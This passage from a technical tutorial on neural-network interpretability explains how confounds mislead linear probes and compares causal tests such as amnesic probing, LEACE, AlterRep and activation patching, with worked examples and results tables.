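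With so few examples, a probe can easily learn such cues. The ordinary probe classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. Many directions can separate the training images this well, and nothing in the training data favours the one that detects the object.

### What the 74% proves

A probe reached a respectable 74% accuracy without a single example of its concept. This doesn't prove that ordinary probes get most of their accuracy from confounds, because the first probe was used to choose the examples for the second.

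Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, shows how much information such a choice can carry. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then labelled the training images with the network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 images whose labels were wrong. A new network trained only on these images got 49.7% of the test set right, where chance is 10%. Wallace attributes this to the wrong labels leaking information about the network that produced them.

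Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Wallace was discussing, replied that the leak consists of useful features. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label other green images "frog", and the second network will learn the same association. This example fits Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' interpretation, but the first network could pass on a feature of the frogs themselves in the same way.

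A variant of the earlier model shows that false-positive probes can succeed without a confound. Suppose the only activation is x = s + noise, with s = 1 for triangles, s = −1 for squares and a noise variance of 1. An ordinary probe with its threshold at zero tells triangles from squares correctly 84% of the time. Its false positives are squares whose noise pushed x above zero, and their average activation is 0.53, compared with −1 for squares in general. A false-positive probe with its threshold midway between these averages, at −0.24, is right 83% of the time, although it was fitted only to squares. Both probes use the same activation, and shape is the only feature that activation encodes.

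In a real network, features of the images cause the "noise". A false positive for "dog" may be a cat, and the second probe may learn to detect fur and four legs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that features of living animals probably matter for the dog probe. These features don't establish that an animal is a dog, but they are quite different from a lawn in the background. They also found that a small shift along the ordinary "dog" vector raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes, so the vector had evidently captured something about dogs.

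The similarity of 0.62 may also come partly from the negative images, since both probes used the same 50, according to the paper's pseudocode. If the activations contained no information about the concept, and each vector were the average of 50 positive images minus the average of those 50 negative ones, the shared negatives alone would produce an expected similarity of about 0.5. The actual probes used logistic regression and did find a signal, so 0.5 isn't an exact baseline, but "sink" and "toilet" probably aren't the right comparison either. Nicolson and colleagues suspected the same effect in their melanoma vectors.

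Using new negative images for the second probe would remove this problem. To remove the leak as well, a researcher could choose the positive images without using the first probe, for example by collecting images of empty roads for "car". If a probe trained on empty roads still detected cars with 74% accuracy, the evidence for a confound would be much stronger.

### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose three kinds of measure for concept alignment, meaning how well a vector captures its intended concept.

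Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with ones from random images that don't contain the concept. A car probe that relies on roads should do badly on these images.

A linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from each position in the image. Each position contributes its activations multiplied by their weights, plus an equal share of the constant. The segmentation score is the fraction of the positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline.

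Augmentation robustness measures how much the probe responds to a change that should leave the concept intact. The changes are a horizontal flip, greyscale, random noise and a new background. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations and v the concept vector, scaled to length 1, then

R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

A value of 1 means that the change never moves the activations along the concept vector.

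They compared five kinds of probe. Two are already familiar, the ordinary classifier and the difference of means. A segmentation probe learns to predict which positions belong to the object. A mixed probe averages the classifier and segmentation vectors, and a joint probe trains for both goals at once. They also tested a pooled version of each, which gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image. In each cell, the second number is for the pooled version:

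| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9%, 84.8% | 55.1%, 57.1% | 0.161, 0.186 | 0.938, 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 80.4%, 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.9% | 0.143, 0.155 | 0.908, 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 63.3%, 72.8% | 59.0%, 60.7% | 0.231, 0.225 | 0.990, 0.993 |
| Mixed | 83.1%, 84.8% | 57.1%, 58.6% | 0.193, 0.205 | 0.957, 0.968 |
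| Joint | 81.5%, 82.1% | 54.4%, 54.7% | 0.147, 0.152 | 0.961, 0.956 |

The ordinary classifier falls from 83% to 55% when the background changes. This is better evidence of a confound than the 74%, because no earlier probe selected these images. But pasted backgrounds look unnatural, and the network may process such images badly. Poor processing and reliance on the background both predict a fall towards 50%, since a random background gives no information about the object. A reversed test, with cars on water and boats on roads, would distinguish them, because reliance on the background would push accuracy below 50% and poor processing alone would not.

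Pooling helps on nearly every measure. Segmentation probes have the highest hard accuracy, but they need outlines for training, and their segmentation scores are high partly because they were trained on segmentation. They also tend to rely on textures, such as shiny metal for "car". More training images improved the classifier but not the difference of means, perhaps because a few counterexamples hardly change an average.

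A random direction would score higher on robustness than the ordinary classifier did on any of the four changes. The layer has about 100,000 activations for a standard-sized image, and in a space that large a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change, so the formula would give it a score of about 0.997. Because a vector can score this high without detecting anything, the measure is useful only for comparing probes that detect the concept about equally well.

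Hard accuracy and the segmentation score also can't detect a confound that is a property of the object itself, such as its colour. The red of a red triangle is inside its outline and stays there when the background changes, so a triangle probe that responds only to the object's colour could have a perfect segmentation score. To expose this confound, the researcher has to recolour the triangle and see whether the probe's score changes, or use mismatched examples, as Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score does.

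Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting whether a probe transfers across conditions, along with measures of how strongly the layer represents the property. Transfer is the most useful of these checks when directions overlap. In the earlier 60-degree example, it would reveal the flaw in the probe trained only on red images, even though that probe's training data contained no correlation between shape and colour.

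The table lists which errors each check can reveal, assuming that the researcher has already named the confound where the check requires one:

| Check | Carry-over from the input | Correlated examples | Overlapping directions | Memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | No | Only if the confound is word identity | No | Yes |
| Labels shuffled within each value of the confound | No | Yes, if the probe reads little else | No | No |
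| Same probe on an untrained network | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Same probe on the raw input | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Classifier given only the confound | No | Shows the risk, not the probe's reliance | No | No |
| Conditional probing | Yes, with the input as baseline | Shows what the activations add to the confound | No | Yes, with word identity as baseline |
| Hard accuracy and segmentation score | No | Only for backgrounds | Only for backgrounds | No |
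| Change in the probe's score after editing the confound | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transfer from one value of the confound to another | No | No | Yes | No |

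## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

To find out whether a network uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the input or the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Decodable but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a property useless for the training task and then checked whether a probe could still decode it. They trained networks on sentence pairs from MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help them choose between the three answers. For comparison, other networks were trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects, and then probed all the networks with sentences in which the property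 varied.

These are the probe accuracies for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word embeddings: ordinary pairs, controlled pairs | Random word embeddings: ordinary pairs, controlled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9%, 82.8% | 63.8%, 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5%, 78.8% | 68.5%, 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1%, 75.5% | 63.9%, 63.8% |

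The probe was almost equally accurate whether or not the property varied in the training task. It couldn't have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in its training sentences. The starting embeddings mattered much more, and most of the information about tense apparently came from the text other researchers had used to train them. The experiment had no untrained baseline, so the rest could have carried over from the input.

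Training also puts no pressure on a network to discard a property that never varies, so in a second experiment Ravichander and colleagues made the property vary at random. The inputs were pairs of strings of a's and b's, and the task was to say whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The network reached 100% accuracy, so its answers can't have depended on c, yet a probe detected c with 90.3% accuracy, against 50.2% for always giving the more common answer. Smaller networks solved the task equally well, but c was harder to decode from them.

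They also tried to suppress c by training the network against an adversary, a classifier trained to detect c while the network learned to make it fail. The adversary ended up no better than guessing, but a new probe trained afterwards detected c with at least 94.5% accuracy at every strength of suppression they tried. One classifier's failure is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone.

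### Changing the input

The most direct test is to change the concept in the input and compare the outputs. If a shape network gives the same outputs when a red triangle is made blue, its outputs don't depend on that change of colour. The test requires no probe and no change to the network.

A changed answer shows that the network depends on colour somewhere, but not necessarily through the activations that the colour probe reads. Some concepts are also hard to change cleanly. A researcher can replace "cat" with "cats", but Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct change to the text for most sensitive concepts, such as the gender of a tweet's author. Changing the activations avoids this difficulty but requires knowing which part of them represents the concept.

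### Erasing a concept by projection

Iterative null-space projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses probes to find that part. The researcher trains a linear probe for the concept and removes its direction w from every activation vector:

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²)·w

The probe's weighted sum w·x′ is now zero for every input, so the probe gives every input the same output. A new probe may still find the concept in another direction, so the researcher trains one on x′, removes its direction too, and repeats until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

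In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words. They erased the property from BERT's last layer, passed the altered activations to the part that predicts words, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Any damage to the activations can lower this accuracy, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy before erasure was about 94%, because in this version of the task BERT can see the word it has to predict.

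| Erased property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
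| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that phrase boundaries were easy to decode from BERT, but erasing them did no harm. Erasing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. They also count grammatical relations among the properties that BERT uses, but the evidence for this is weak because the procedure removed 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and removing as many at random did almost as much damage. They report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure, though six properties are too few to establish this.

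If erasing a property has no effect, that does not prove the network never uses it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier one has lost. When the researchers erased the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Projection removes only what a linear probe can read, so the nonlinear layers that follow may still use what remains.

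### Erasing with a confounded probe

Null-space projection removes whatever the probe detects, including a confound. The earlier least-squares probe, trained on images in which most triangles were red, has weights of 4.24 for the shape activation and 2.4 for the colour activation. With only two activations, projecting out its direction leaves a single coordinate, at right angles to the weights:

(−2.4x_s + 4.24x_c) / 4.87

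The coordinate's mean is −0.49s + 2.61c, with noise of standard deviation 1. It still depends on shape, but with the opposite sign. Being a triangle and being red both raised the probe's score, but being a triangle now lowers the coordinate, while being red still raises it. Among red objects, a new probe could tell triangles from squares 69% of the time.

Suppose the next layer of the network classifies an object as a triangle if the shape activation is positive and as a square otherwise. This rule ignores colour and is right 84% of the time. After the projection, the shape activation averages −1.04 for red triangles and +1.04 for blue squares. The projection was meant to erase shape, but it has made the network's answers depend on colour. The network now classifies nearly every red object as a square and nearly every blue one as a triangle, so its accuracy on the original collection falls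 to 12%.

The conclusion that this network uses shape would still be correct, but the same erasure can also produce a false positive. Suppose the next layer names colours with 99.9% accuracy and reads only the colour activation. The first projection lowers this accuracy to 98.5%. The remaining coordinate still predicts shape with 88% accuracy, because most triangles are red, so the procedure removes it too, and colour accuracy falls to 50%. Someone who took this drop as evidence of use would wrongly conclude that the network needs shape to name colours.

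A better first probe would not have prevented this. If it had removed only the shape activation, colour would still have predicted shape with 90% accuracy in this collection, and the next probe would have removed colour. On a balanced set, the procedure would have stopped after the first step and left colour intact.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general result about removing a concept by repeatedly projecting out the direction a probe finds. They assume the same favourable conditions as in their proof that max-margin probes can give weight to a confound even when the concept alone separates the classes. If the probe gives weight to both the concept and the confound, the first projection mixes the two groups of activations, and later projections can't undo the mixing. If it gives weight only to the confound, the projection damages the confound and leaves the concept untouched. Each further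 projection in a new direction shrinks the activations, so enough of them can destroy all the information in the layer.

The experiments that go with the theorem used classifiers that did not rely on the concept, because their training data contained only one value of it. Erasing the concept should therefore not have affected them. When Kumar and colleagues erased negation words from a network trained to detect contradictions, its accuracy fell to chance whenever the two labels were correlated in the probe's examples. With two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

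Stopping the erasure early didn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues checked this in their generated text, where the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. When task accuracy first began to drop, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 0.25, more than before the erasure. They conclude that amnesic probing will falsely indicate that such networks use the concept.

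Elazar and colleagues warned that their probes might rely on correlated features. As a control, they gave the network the correct label of the erased property and retrained its output layer to see whether word accuracy recovered. For the 12 parts of speech, it recovered to 97.3%. But recovery is hard to interpret when the property predicts the answer. In the colour example, supplying the shape label after both projections would raise colour accuracy from 50% to 90%, although the network never used shape. Removing random directions is not an adequate control either, because in a large layer they would rarely include much of the confound.

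### Erasing by equalising averages

*LEACE* (2023), whose title stands for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula that needs only one step. For a yes-or-no concept, it amounts to

x′ = x − (w·(x − μ) / w·g)·g

where μ is the average activation vector, g contains each activation's covariance with the concept, and w contains the weights of the least-squares probe. The difference from null-space projection is that the correction runs along g, not along w. This is the direction that Haufe and colleagues' transformation recovers from a probe's weights.

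After the correction, examples with and without the concept have the same average activations. No linear probe can then do better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the formula, as measured by the usual training losses. Among all linear corrections that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least. If the concept's label is available for every example, subtracting the part of the activations predicted from the label, as in confound regression, achieves the same result with an even smaller change.

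Two classes can have the same average over a whole collection and still differ within part of it. When LEACE is applied to shape in the triangle collection, it leaves one coordinate, proportional to 2.4x_s − x_c, with a mean of 2.4s − 3c. Triangles and squares both average zero across the whole collection. But red triangles average −0.6 and red squares −5.4, with noise of standard deviation 2.6, so a probe used only on red objects could still get shape right 82% of the time.

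*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no better formula can avoid this. When two yes-or-no labels are correlated, removing all linear information about one from the collection as a whole either removes all linear information about the other too, or leaves the erased label readable among examples that have the same value of the other label. In the triangle collection, shape stays readable among red objects because the activations still carry information about colour.

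The effect also occurs in real encoders. He and colleagues applied LEACE to chest X-ray embeddings to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, while keeping the embeddings useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. After erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The same happened with pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, for all four encoders they tested.

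To fix this, they equalise the averages separately within each value of the other label. For the triangle collection, they remove the difference between triangles and squares among red objects and again among blue ones. This leaves only the information in the colour activation, so a network that names colours keeps its 99.9% accuracy and the false positive disappears.

It also makes the network that names shapes call red objects triangles, because the corrected shape activation equals 0.24 times the colour activation. The network's accuracy on the original collection rises from 84% to 90%, and the loss shows only on a balanced set, where accuracy is 50%. The images used to measure the network's behaviour therefore need balancing as much as those used for the erasure. The remedy also requires labels for the confound. He and colleagues designed it to protect privacy, not to test what a network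 uses.

### Changing a concept instead of erasing it

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply to Kumar and colleagues that the worst problems come from erasing a concept, not from altering activations in general. They point out that the subject of an English sentence can be singular or plural but must have number. Activations changed from singular to plural therefore correspond to a possible input, but activations with number erased do not.

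They also object that earlier critics showed only that a network could be retrained to use a supposedly erased property. The objection doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, where the classifier stayed frozen during the erasure.

To compare methods, Canby and colleagues altered the subject's number in BERT's last layer, in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". They then applied separate validation probes, trained on data in which the subject's number was independent of the nearby noun's. Completeness measures how close the subject probe's output comes to the intended result, which is full confidence in the new number after a change and a 50–50 split after an erasure. Selectivity, defined differently here than in Hewitt and Liang, measures how little the probe output for the nearby noun changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

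| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: changes number with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: changes number with a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative null-space projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, another linear erasure method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same kind of probes as null-space projection but pushes the activations to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries. In most settings, it reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb form from 98.6% to almost zero, as one would expect if BERT uses the subject's number. Which methods were more reliable depended on the layer, and in the first nine layers it was the nonlinear ones.

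The low completeness of the erasure methods may be partly an artefact. If a validation probe assigned "singular" a probability of 85% for every erased activation, its output would not indicate whether the original was singular or plural, but completeness would still be only 0.30. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the probes were not trained on erased activations. The selectivity score covers only one other property, so it can't rule out damage to the rest.

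Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, repeated the agreement test on two newer models. AlterRep had a reliability of 0.77 on Llama 3 8B but only 0.49 on the much smaller Pythia-70M, where its selectivity was 0.32. Their own method scored 0.87 and 0.89. It shifts the activations in whatever direction most favours the plural verb over the singular one, or the reverse. This is useful for controlling a model, but because the method is designed to change the output, the change isn't evidence that the model normally uses the subject's number.

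### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with activations from another input. To test for shape, a researcher runs the network on a red triangle and saves the activations of one layer. The researcher then runs it on a red square, replaces some of that layer's activations with the saved ones, and computes the later layers from the result. If the answer changes from "square" to "triangle", the replaced activations carry information that the network uses to distinguish the two images.

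Replacing the whole layer shows little, because the later layers then receive exactly what they would have received from the triangle. The test is informative when the researcher replaces only a few units, one position in the image, or the component along a concept vector. The researcher can choose units or positions without a probe, but needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. For language, Khorasani and colleagues used pairs such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", where the expected next words are "he" and "she".

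Confounds in a probe also affect swapping along its concept vector. With the tilted shape probe, a red triangle scores 11.44 on average and a blue triangle −2.96. To give the red triangle the blue triangle's score, we move its activations along the probe's weights, which lowers its shape activation from 1 to −1.57. A network that uses only this activation would now output "square", although both images showed triangles.

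As a control in the same example, a researcher can swap the supposed shape component between two objects of the same shape but different colours. If the network's answer changes, the concept vector contains something other than shape.

### Recolouring the triangle

An experimenter can test whether the shape network uses colour by editing the image. They could change the pinkish-red triangle from the earlier example to a bluish green that is as far from the grey background as the original colour. They could also change the triangle to match the background's grey exactly.

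| Image | If colour only helps to find the outline | If red also counts as evidence for a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | "Triangle" | "Triangle" |
| Green triangle | "Triangle" | "Triangle" less often |
| Red square | "Square" | "Triangle" more often |
| Grey triangle on the same grey | A guess | A guess |

According to the figure-ground account, changing the triangle from red to green should not affect the network's answer, but changing it to grey should stop the network from recognising the triangle. A difference in colour can therefore be necessary for recognising the triangle without being evidence for a triangle over a square. Testing with a grey triangle can't distinguish the two columns, because any network needs some contrast. It also can't show that the network needs hue, because the edit removes differences in brightness too. A test for hue needs an object and background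 that are equally bright. The colours should also be ones that the network saw in training, or a wrong answer may only mean that the colour was unfamiliar.

The results of erasing a direction inside the network are just as easy to misread. In the earlier example, the unit u₁ responded to pixels redder than the background, u₂ responded to pixels less red than the background, and their sum gave the object's mask. A probe that distinguishes red objects from green ones has the direction u₁ − u₂. Projecting out this direction changes the values for red, (0.5, 0), and for green, (0, 0.5), to (0.25, 0.25). The sum is still 0.5, so the network still finds both objects, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it doesn't use colour, even though both units respond to colour differences.

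A probe that distinguishes red pixels from the grey background puts all its weight on u₁. Projecting out that direction turns red pixels into (0, 0), the same as the background, so red objects disappear while green ones remain. The network then fails on red triangles, and a researcher may conclude that it uses redness to recognise triangles. Testing the network on red squares would correct this mistake. If red only reveals the outline, the network will fail on red squares too, but if red had made it more likely to answer "triangle", erasing red should make it better at recognising red squares.
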